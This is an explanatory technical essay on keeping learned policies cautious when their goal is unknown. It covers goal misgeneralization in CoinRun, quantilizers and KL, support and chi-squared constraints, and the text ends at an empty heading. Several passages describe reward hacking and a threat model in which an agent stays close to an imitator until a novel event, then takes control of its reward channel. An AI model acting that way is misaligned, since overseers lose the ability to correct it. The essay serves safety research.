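# Caution about a policy's actions when its goal is unknown: reference policies, ensembles and asking for help

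## What can be hedged when a policy has no written objective

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. A chess program's policy, for example, gives a probability for each legal move. Most policies of interest today are neural networks, which engineers train rather than write by hand. A network may have done well in training because it pursues the goal its designers had in mind, or because it pursues some other goal that happened to call for the same actions, and its output looks the same in both cases. Since nobody can look up the goal, anyone who wants the policy to be cautious needs a method that works on its actions. Researchers have tried keeping the policy close to one they trust, comparing several policies with one another, and having the policy stop or ask for help when those policies disagree.

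### Where policies come from

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase the expected sum of rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sorts the methods by what they learn. Value-based methods learn Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s, and pick the action with the highest value. Model-based methods learn how actions change the environment and what rewards follow, and use that to plan. Policy-based methods adjust the action probabilities π(a|s) directly, and the simplest ones learn only these probabilities.

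Imitation is the other common route. Its simplest form is behavioural cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as ordinary supervised learning on pairs of situations and expert actions. A network is trained to minimise the average difference between its suggested actions and the expert's. The method treats the expert's action as correct and uses no reward.

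A system that estimates reward has an obvious way to be cautious. Suppose it estimates that action A will earn 8, give or take 6, and that B will earn 5, give or take 1. A pessimistic rule compares the low ends, 2 and 4, and chooses B. If we have only a policy network that outputs 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, we have no reward estimate to lower. The 0.9 means only that training left the network choosing A nine times in ten. It is not the probability that A is right, and it does not mean that A is nine times as valuable as B.

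The training reward was written down, but it only shaped the network and is not part of it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, contrast such a network with PlaNet, which generates candidate action sequences, predicts where each would lead and scores the predicted results with a learned reward model. An engineer could distrust those scores, or train several reward models and take the lowest score. In a single network without such a model, any goal is implicit in the weights and activations, and Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far existing networks of this kind plan towards goals at all.

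### The moved coin

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that Cobbe and colleagues built for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well trained agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the agent dies, takes the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps. A program generates a practically endless supply of levels, and the algorithms of 2018 already learned to play almost perfectly when trained on enough of them.

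Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test of which goal agents had learned. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was worth a reward of 10 and was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to a random reachable spot and ran the trained agents without further learning. The agents still jumped the gaps and dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

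The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fit the training levels equally well because, while the coin stays at the end, a policy that pursues either one takes the same actions and earns the same reward. The designers wanted the agents to reach the coin, but the agents behaved as if they had learned to reach the right-hand end.

Counting coins alone would have hidden much of this, because a character running right bumps into many coins by accident and can look like a mediocre player rather than one with the wrong goal. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the test, and the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper finds it plausible that the gap of 3.63 points came only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. When the agent missed the coin, it passed it and kept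 moving to the right.

Langosco and colleagues also found that agents went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. This failure is therefore easy to fix once someone thinks of moving the coin, but caution about actions is meant for failures that nobody anticipated.

### A wrong goal and plain incompetence

This failure is called goal misgeneralization. In new situations, the agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish it from incompetence using an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a partner bot shows the order. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent. When they instead swapped in a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong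 order, the agent followed it smoothly around the obstacles, collecting repeated penalties although it could observe its own reward. This second failure is goal misgeneralization because the agent still navigated well but pursued the wrong goal. It also led to a worse score than getting stuck, since standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

Their definition requires that the model has the capabilities the intended goal needs in the new setting, and that its behaviour there fits some other goal. It makes no claim about desires or about a goal stored inside the network. Shah and colleagues say the problem arises because two settings of the network's parameters can both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one training finds depends on the architecture's biases and on chance factors such as the random starting values.

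It is hard to predict which feature of its training goal an agent will pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched in colour but not shape, 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents on coloured shapes in small mazes and found that shape tended to matter more than colour. The two results don't contradict each other, because the set-ups differ in several ways, but they are a reason to distrust rules of thumb about which features a network will have learned to pursue.

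A policy can also perform well in training without having learned the true goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) scale rewards so that a whole episode scores between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy, and let ε be the margin by which training may fall short of the best possible score. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, some policy counts as near-optimal in training but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and does meaningfully worse on the true goal. In the original CoinRun test, α was zero. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not whether training will find it. The 2% experiment suggests that even a small share of distinguishing levels can help a lot.

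### Reading the goal off the network

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained an actor, which is the policy, alongside a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. The critic seems similar to a written objective, so it might be used to recover the policy's goal, and caution could then be applied to that goal. They gave the critic 950 images from various stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

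Worse, the critic and the actor had learned different proxies. In levels with a permeable end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. The actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. An engineer who lowered the critic's estimates out of pessimism would have been hedging about reaching the wall, although the actor's proxy was moving right.

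Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward from observed behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that infinitely many reward functions may fit an observed policy in a fixed environment. A reward that is the same everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change which behaviour is optimal. Those ambiguities are mostly harmless. The damaging one arises when two rewards fit everything observed but would favour different behaviour elsewhere, as the two CoinRun goals do. Amin and Singh show that an observer can remove this ambiguity, but in CoinRun that means watching the agent in levels where the coin has moved. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) quantifies the ambiguity for the most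 common models of how behaviour relates to reward, and adds that even small sets of assumptions about that relation need checking, because human behaviour is too complex for a simple model to capture.

We can hedge over goals or over actions. To hedge over goals, we need a list of candidate goals with some weight on each. We score every action under each goal, such as "reach the coin" and "reach the end", and when the scores conflict, we pick an action that does tolerably under both, or ask for help. We can hedge over actions without listing goals, by comparing the policy's action probabilities with a second set for the same situation.

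### Terms for comparing policies

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use, such as a change in the coin's position. The support of a policy in a situation is the set of actions to which it gives non-zero probability. Neural networks usually give every action some probability, so in practice the support includes only actions whose probability is above a small threshold.

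KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a policy π and a comparison policy ρ in one situation,

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / ρ(a) ),

where the sum runs over the actions a. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take two actions, right and left, and let ρ give them 0.9 and 0.1. A policy with 0.5 and 0.5 has a divergence of 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), about 0.51 nats. A policy that always goes right has ln(1/0.9), about 0.11. But if ρ never goes left and π sometimes does, the divergence is infinite, however rarely π does it. The order matters too: swap the two policies in the first example and the answer is about 0.37. In the order written above, dropping one of the comparison policy's rarer actions is cheap, and adding one that it rules out is prohibitively dear.

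Uncertainty also comes in two kinds, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from inherent randomness, so no further study will help anyone predict how a fair coin will land. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data could remove it. For example, someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about the coin, but a dictionary would settle the question. Doubt about which goal a CoinRun agent has learned is epistemic.

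A single policy's probabilities do not distinguish variation among its demonstrators from a lack of training data. A network may output 0.5 for each branch of a fork because its demonstrators went both ways, or because it never saw a fork in training. A high probability is not a sign of safety either. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier that misread a picture as a typewriter keyboard with 83.14% certainty.

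An ensemble is a set of policies or models, called members, trained for the same task. Suppose ten members choose between left and right at a fork. If all ten give each direction a probability of 0.5, the uncertainty looks inherent. If five give left a probability of 1 and the other five give right a probability of 1, the average is the same, but the members disagree, probably because the training data did not settle which way to go.

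An agent abstains when it takes no action or gives no answer, and defers when it hands the decision to a mentor, a person or stronger policy it can ask. Classifiers with such a "reject option" go back to 1970. Abstaining is not always harmless for an agent in motion, since doing nothing doesn't help a character in the middle of a jump over lava.

### Three forms of caution

Engineers who don't know a new policy's goal can still keep it close to a reference policy that they trust to avoid the harms at issue, perhaps one that copies careful people. They can penalize KL divergence from the reference policy during training, or forbid any action to which the reference policy assigns zero probability. Both methods require a reference policy that would avoid the harmful action in the situation where the new policy would take it.

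Comparing several policies requires less trust in any one of them. Engineers train an ensemble, run its members in the same situation and measure how much their actions differ. If some members have learned "reach the coin" and others "reach the right-hand end", they act alike throughout training but differ at the first level where the coin is behind the character. A rule could then allow only actions that every member supports. But if every training run produces the same wrong goal, there will be no disagreement to measure.

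An agent can act alone while the ensemble members agree, or while it stays near the reference policy, and abstain or defer once the disagreement or distance passes a threshold. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested asking for help in CoinRun itself. Each request takes up the mentor's time, so the threshold has to be high enough to keep the agent useful, but the agent still has to detect a problem before it acts.

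These methods help only if something in the actions looks unusual when the goal is wrong, and some of the evidence is discouraging. Langosco and colleagues tested a formal measure of whether behaviour is goal-directed, which compares the probability of a path under a mixture of goal-seekers with its probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies. On a simple grid, a path that wandered at random got a probability of 0.0674 of coming from a goal-seeker. A path that led efficiently to the wrong place got 0.9999, as did a path to the right one. The measure detects incompetence very well but doesn't distinguish a wrong goal from the right one. Their definition therefore adds a condition that the reward in the new environment be low, but an agent in use may have no reward signal to check.

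Brown and Young's maze experiments support the same conclusion. Their agents had each trained on one goal object or on two in sequence, and then met pairs of objects that nothing in training had taught them to rank. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. These are toy environments, but the agents' behaviour outside training was orderly, so an alarm that detects only erratic behaviour would rarely have triggered.

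In CoinRun, too, a good player runs right and jumps on time in almost every frame. A policy's action reveals its goal only in particular frames, such as one where the coin lies behind the character, and only when compared with the action of a policy that would turn back for the coin. A reference policy, an ensemble member or a mentor might turn back, but if all of them would run on to the wall, the comparison won't reveal a problem.

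## Keeping a policy within what a reference policy would do

Suppose engineers know the exact probability that the reference policy gives to any action in any situation. (In practice they often have only a learned imitation of the policy they trust, which adds errors.) They want a new policy that beats the reference at some task, but their score for the task may leave out harms that the reference avoids. The constraints below differ in how common those harms can become.

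In a toy example, an agent chooses between left and right twenty times in a row, and the reference policy picks each with probability 0.5. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible routes, going left every time, ends in disaster, so the reference policy causes the disaster about once in a million runs. Each left turn earns a point, so the disastrous route scores highest.

### Forbidding what the reference never does

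The simplest rule forbids any action that the reference policy has no chance of taking. It comes from work on learning from a fixed dataset, where the worry was missing data rather than a wrong goal. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) examines why standard methods fail in that setting. Q-learning estimates an action's value from the reward it brings plus the highest estimated value among the actions available in the next situation. If the action with that highest estimate never appears in the data, the estimate may be wrong. An agent that could still act would try the action and correct the error, but with a fixed dataset the error remains and spreads to the estimates for earlier situations.

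Fujimoto and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on a million recorded steps of an expert controlling a simulated one-legged robot. The agent soon preferred actions the expert did not take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. In another test, two agents learned from the same data, and the one that had not collected the data did much worse in every trial.

Batch-constrained Q-learning takes the maximum estimated value only over actions that the dataset contains for a given situation. If the environment is deterministic and the data consist of whole trajectories, the method provably finds the best policy that stays within the data. From any situation in the data, that policy does at least as well as the policy that collected the data. For robots with continuous actions, a network trained on the data proposes several plausible actions, a second network adjusts them slightly,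 and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. With one proposal and no adjustment, the method is imitation, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of proposals and the size of the allowed adjustments increase. Given data from a demonstrator who acted at random 30% of the time, the method beat the demonstrator by a wide margin.

In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) keep the reference policy's probability for any action that appears too rarely in the data. For example, the reference might give three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their estimated values might be 4, 6 and 50, with the third action appearing in the data only twice. The method leaves the third action at 0.2 and moves the remaining 0.8 to the second, the better of the two well-tested actions. They prove that, with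 a confidence the engineer chooses, the new policy is worse than the reference by at most a set margin. Requiring more examples before trusting an action reduces the statistical error in that margin but leaves less room to improve. A looser variant is also allowed to lower the third action's probability. This variant lacks the proof but did better in most of their experiments.

Both proofs concern the recorded reward, so they don't protect against a harm that the reward omits. The support rule gives some protection. If the reference gives every action on a route some probability, it gives the whole route some probability, so the new policy can cause only harms that the reference could also cause in the same environment. But the rule doesn't limit how often the new policy causes them. Left is within the reference's support at each of the twenty forks, so the rule allows a policy that always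 goes left and causes the disaster every time.

Counting data happens to help in this case. With 1,000 recorded runs and a requirement of ten examples per action, the method of Laroche and colleagues would follow the score for about six left turns. After that there are too few examples, so the policy returns to the reference's even odds for the other fourteen forks, and the disaster happens about once in 16,000 runs. That is still about sixty times the reference's rate, and it would be higher with a larger dataset.

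### Sampling from the reference's best actions

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization in 2015 to limit how much more often a policy takes an action than the reference does. A quantilizer ranks the reference's possible actions by score, keeps the best fraction q, measured by the reference's probability, and samples from those actions in proportion to that probability. With q = 0.1, it samples from the highest-scoring actions that together account for 10% of the reference's probability.

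The guarantee takes two lines. The actions it keeps have total reference probability q, so to make their probabilities sum to 1 the quantilizer divides each by q. No action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ ρ(a) / q.

Let C(a) be the harm done by action a, which is unknown but never negative. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference's. The engineer doesn't need to know C for this bound to hold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives typical bounds of 10 times the reference's expected harm for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

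If the agent quantilizes over whole routes with q = 0.01, the disastrous route gets a probability of at most 100 in 1,048,576, or about one in ten thousand. This bound doesn't hold if the agent quantilizes at every fork. With q = 0.5, it keeps the better half of the options each time, which is always the left turn, so the disaster becomes certain. Each step can multiply a route's probability by 1/q, so over T steps the factor can reach (1/q)^T, which is a million for q = 0.1 and six steps.

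Harm compounds this way only if it builds up over steps or early actions lead to worse situations. If each step's harm is independent of the earlier steps, each step contributes at most 1/q times its usual harm, so the total is also at most 1/q times its usual value. Choosing whole plans avoids this compounding but requires sampling and scoring complete plans. One approximation is to draw n plans from the reference policy and run the one with the best score. A plan can be chosen only if it is drawn, so its probability rises by at most a factor of n.

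MIRI's announcement also lists repeated games, and settings where the reference's ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, as cases where quantilizers do badly. But quantilizers address an old objection that an agent told to do "well enough" might build a second agent that maximizes the score, since that would certainly be good enough. A quantilizer will rarely do this if the reference almost never would.

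A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the condition that harm is never negative. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) splits true performance into the written score and an unwritten remainder, and assumes only that the remainder averages at least −k under the reference. If the remainder can never be positive, a quantilizer loses at most k/q to it, and no other strategy has a better worst case. But suppose half of the reference's actions carry a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The remainder averages zero, so k is zero, yet a quantilizer with q = 0.5 that happens to keep the harmful half loses 1,000 every time. Carey shows that when hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only copying the reference has any guarantee.

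Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent sees a flawed score. For example, a one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward when the real aim was to travel. In all three tasks, agents that maximized the flawed score gamed it and did worse than quantilizers. The strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) also clearly beat plain imitation on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was video pinball, the only task that met the theorem's conditions. However, the quantilizers were networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand human games, and both their ranking and their sampling were inexact, so the pinball result is evidence against the approximation more than against the theorem.

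### A price on KL divergence

A KL penalty replaces the cap with a price. Training maximizes the expected score minus β · KL(π ‖ ρ), where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. For a single choice the best policy has a closed form, which *AlphaPO* (2025) restates for language models and which rearranges to

π(a) = ρ(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where r(a) is the score and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. An action that the reference rules out stays ruled out. But with β = 0.1, each extra point of score multiplies an action's odds by e^10, about 22,000, and there is no limit on that factor unless the score itself has one.

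We can still ask what a fixed KL budget guarantees about one bad event. Sort all possible runs into those in which the event happens and those in which it doesn't. By the data-processing inequality, merging outcomes in this way can never increase KL divergence. If the event has probability p₀ under the reference and p under the new policy, then

KL(π ‖ ρ) ≥ p · ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

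If an event has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, a KL divergence budget of 10 nats lets a new policy raise that chance to about 76%, and a budget of 1 nat lets it reach about 9.5%. Holding the event to 1% requires a budget of about 0.08 nats. A policy can reach these limits exactly by behaving just like the reference except that it makes the event more common. A budget small enough to stop such a policy also stops most of the improvement the engineers wanted.

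The divergence here is the expected sum of the per-step divergences over the whole run. A seemingly strict limit averaging 0.01 nats per step therefore allows 10 nats over 1,000 steps.

KL divergence is weak against rare events because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and a few enormous ratios barely move that average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can have a divergence of up to ln 100, about 4.6 nats, and it holds the one-in-a-million event to one in ten thousand. An engineer who knew only that the divergence was 4.6 nats could rule out nothing below about 38%. (Total variation distance, the largest gap between two policies' probabilities for any event, bounds the event directly, but a cap low enough to help is also very restrictive.)

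### When scores have heavy tails

KL penalties are most commonly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a reward model on people's judgements of a language model's answers, then train the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for diverging from its starting policy. They add the penalty because the reward model makes mistakes, especially on text unlike its training data.

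*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when limiting a policy's KL divergence from a reference policy keeps it from exploiting errors in its score. The paper treats the score as true value plus error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. If it is, some policies get an arbitrarily high expected score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but no more true value than the reference.

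Suppose a policy raises the combined probability of all outcomes with an error above t to 10/t. Its average score goes up by roughly 10, since each of these outcomes is worth at least t. If the reference policy produces such errors with probability 1/t³, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 0.02 nats at t = 10,000 and only 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. The policy can therefore gain the same 10 points with less divergence by making rarer and more extreme errors. If the reference had a lighter tail, with probability e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be close to 10 nats at either threshold.

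This first result is disappointing for true value but not dangerous, because the policy changes its behaviour in only one run out of 100,000 and otherwise matches the reference. But the theorem holds for any heavy-tailed quantity, which could include harm. If the losses a reference policy causes are heavy-tailed, as financial losses are, a policy can stay within a KL budget close to zero and still have an expected loss of any size.

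Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit when error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. They scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two open reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one they found just 1% of the time would diverge from the reference by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, too little to justify the divergence. Yet they doubt that error and true value are independent in practice, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked. They show that some policies can earn high reward and stay close to the reference while adding little true value, and that the penalty would not exclude them, but they don't think training would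 necessarily find them.

### Actions and the situations they lead to

A policy can take nearly the same actions as the reference and still lead to very different outcomes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin controller whose score puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference, so its action probabilities look almost the same. The small shortfalls add up, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

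They therefore constrain the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. They also replace KL with chi-squared divergence, χ², which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a χ² divergence of at most 99. A χ² budget of 99 by itself limits the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 1%, compared with 38% for the matching KL budget.

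Their theorem assumes that the flawed score has a correlation r with the true reward on the situations and actions the reference meets. It assumes nothing about how the two compare elsewhere. Measured in standard deviations under the reference,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (gain in score − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

With r = 0.8, a gain of 1 in the score and a χ² of 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5. With the same gain and a χ² of 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the engineer can't be sure of any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give such a bound in general. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

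They tested the idea in several simulators. The table gives the true reward policies reached in three of them, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Simulator | No constraint | Reference itself | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
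| Blood glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Each of the constraints prevents the collapse shown in the first column. In the glucose simulator, the penalty on actions gave a policy no better than the reference, while the penalty on occupancy achieved most of the possible improvement. These figures make every method look slightly better than it would in practice, because each row uses the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, and an engineer who could measure the true reward wouldn't need the constraint. Measuring the correlation r also requires the true reward. Occupancy is also hard to compute, so estimating it required training an extra network.

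When a chatbot gives a single answer, constraining its actions is the same as constraining its outcomes, because the answer is both. In that setting, χ² did slightly better than KL (16.94 against 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy). Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of constraint to differ once language models act over many turns or use tools.

### What language-model developers do

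The recipes published in 2025 for training language models to reason disagree about whether to keep a reference at all. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published system for large-scale reinforcement learning, has no KL term in its objective. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows it and drops the term too. Others kept one. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce a well-known reasoning model, the REINFORCE++ method subtracts a KL penalty from the reward token by token, and the Kimi team added a penalty of its own. (The survey also prints a KL term in DAPO's objective, but DAPO's own statement of it has none.)

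DAPO still limits updates through clipping, which compares each token's new probability with its probability under the policy that generated the current batch of text, and removes the incentive to move the ratio between them outside a narrow band. This keeps single updates small but doesn't keep the policy near any fixed reference, because the comparison policy changes during training. If each update raised an action's probability by a fifth, 76 updates would take it from one in a million to near certainty.

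Keeping the KL term but periodically resetting the reference to the current policy has a similar weakness. With a budget of one nat, the one-in-a-million event can reach 9.5%. If the reference is then reset and one more nat is allowed, it can reach 68%. After a few resets, the budget does little to limit how far the policy can move from the one the engineers originally trusted.

Dropping the penalty is easier to defend when the reward comes from checking an answer against a known correct one, as in DAPO's training. The penalty was mainly meant to keep the policy from exploiting mistakes in a learned reward model, and this kind of training doesn't use one. However, a correct training reward doesn't prevent goal misgeneralization, as the CoinRun experiments showed.

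### What the constraints cost, and what they miss

All of these methods lose some performance, and how much depends on how much of the possible improvement requires behavior that is unusual for the reference policy. In the pandemic simulator, the best constrained policy closed only about a fifth of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, compared with more than four fifths in traffic control.

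No choice of divergence measure removes this problem, because a probability ratio doesn't show whether a rare action is good or bad. If the reference finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, a policy that finds it 76% of the time must be allowed a divergence of 10 nats, and that same allowance would let a one-in-a-million disaster happen 76% of the time. The problem is smaller when the reference is already competent, because the policy then needs to diverge less from it.

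The constraints also don't prevent behaviour that is ordinary for the reference. In CoinRun, engineers might pick a reference that they trust to avoid lava and monsters, perhaps one that copies careful players from levels where the coin was always at the end. Suppose this reference runs right in 95% of frames. A policy that always runs right stays within the reference's support, diverges from it by about 0.05 nats per frame, makes no action more than 1.06 times as likely as the reference does, and finishes where the reference usually finishes. Both policies run past the coin if it is moved to an earlier part of the level.

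If the reference policy turned back 99% of the time whenever the coin was behind it, a policy that kept running would add 4.6 nats of divergence in every such frame, and the total would soon exceed any sensible limit. But that reference would already pursue the coin in the new levels, so engineers who had it could use it to play the game.

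## What happens when the reference policy is itself learned

Engineers rarely know the exact probabilities that a trusted policy assigns to actions. If the trusted policy is a group of careful people (the mentor), the engineers have a record of what those people did and a network trained to predict it. They keep the new policy close to this imitator and hope that this also keeps it close to the mentor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that it may not, and that a better imitator doesn't remove the problem.

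### Close to the imitator, far from the mentor

Even when a new policy and the mentor both have a small KL divergence from the imitator, the new policy's divergence from the mentor can be infinite. Cohen and colleagues show this with a single yes-or-no choice (a Bernoulli distribution). The mentor never chooses yes, while the imitator and the new policy both choose yes with probability ε/2, where ε can be any positive number up to 1. The new policy's divergence from the imitator is zero because the two are identical, and the mentor's divergence from the imitator is below ε. But the new policy's divergence from the mentor is infinite, because the new policy sometimes chooses yes and the mentor never does.

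With ε = 0.02, the imitator chooses yes 1% of the time and the mentor's divergence from it is about 0.01 nats. Even a well-trained imitator can choose yes this often. If it began by treating every possible rate of yes as equally likely, then saw the mentor choose no 98 times in a row, the correct probability of yes on the next choice would be exactly 1%.

Training penalizes an imitator for giving low probability to something the mentor did, which makes KL(mentor ‖ imitator) small. Safety requires a small KL(policy ‖ mentor), and training the imitator doesn't control that. If the imitator gives an action 1% probability, an optimizer with a KL budget of 1 nat from the imitator can choose that action about 36% of the time.

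The other constraints have the same gap. This imitator gives yes a probability of 1%, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that samples from it can choose yes 10% of the time. A rule that forbids actions outside the imitator's support blocks yes only if the engineers count 1% as zero.

### How an optimizer buys a simple behaviour

The main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of many candidate models of the mentor, giving more weight to those that predict the mentor well. Here the candidates are all the computer programs that can make such predictions, and each extra bit of program length halves a candidate's starting weight. This scheme is called Solomonoff induction. The complexity K of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

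An event is any condition on the history so far, such as "the next action will probably send an email to the White House". It is unprecedented if it has never happened before. Theorem 1 concerns the moment when an unprecedented event E occurs. From then on, some policy gets an expected score as close to the maximum as we like, while its total divergence from the imitator stays below Δ bits, where

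Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d.

Here U is the rule that computes the score, and d is a constant for the code of a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. The number s tells the search when it has found a good enough policy. It is the target score multiplied by the probability that the Bayesian model gave to the history so far, and aiming slightly lower can make it a simpler number. One bit is about 0.69 nats. (The paper prints the bound with a division by log 2, but the last step of its proof gives Δ · ln 2 nats.)

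The proof takes any program in the mixture and constructs a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens. From then on, the second program searches for a high-scoring policy and predicts that the mentor will follow it. It is at most Δ bits longer than the original, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.

A program and its twin make the same predictions until E happens, so earlier data can't favour one over the other. Every program has a twin, so when E first occurs the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. They all predict the same high-scoring policy, so the imitator gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it. The log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's is therefore at most Δ · ln 2, and so is the KL divergence, which is an average of that log.

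If Δ were 20 bits, the twins would hold about a millionth of the weight, and switching to the high-scoring policy would incur a penalty of at most 13.9 nats. The penalty is the same whether the agent then acts for a minute or for years, because once the agent has taken a few of the unusual actions, which the twins predicted and most other programs did not, the imitator assigns a higher probability to further actions of that kind.

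The agent doesn't need to use any of its divergence budget before E. Divergence adds up over time, and copying the imitator adds none, so a policy can copy it until something simple and new happens and then use the whole budget. The bound doesn't depend on the mentor's character, so it holds even if the mentor would never behave this way.

A high-scoring policy is harmful only if the score is flawed. Cohen and colleagues worry about an agent that can secure near-maximal reward permanently only by taking control of how people issue the reward. In that case, any budget above Δ bits allows such a policy, and the best policy within the budget must score at least as well.

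The paper gives no figure for Δ, though its size matters a good deal. A budget of 20 nats covers about 29 bits, far too few to encode a search program in any ordinary programming language. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the switch could use up to 693 nats, more than a chatbot would normally have for a single answer. But an agent with an average budget of 0.01 nats per action would accumulate that much in about 69,000 actions. The theorem is therefore more worrying for long-running agents than for single replies.

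### Why more data barely helps

In familiar situations, an imitator with more data rules out more of what the mentor would never do. But the amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound, and more data helps there only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event "it is now step T". Some very large values of T, such as ten to the power of a hundred, have very short descriptions, and there is always another such value still to come.

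The agent doesn't have to wait for such a number, which might take a long time to come up, because every step is unprecedented when it occurs. Describing step n takes roughly log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, which is about 29 bits for step one million and 50 for step one trillion. A history a million times longer therefore adds only about 22 bits, or 15 nats, to this event's share of the bound.

The clock is a convenient example for a proof, but real novelty is more varied. Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. They conclude that engineers who want a reference policy for a goal-directed agent should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation.

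### Total variation distance does worse

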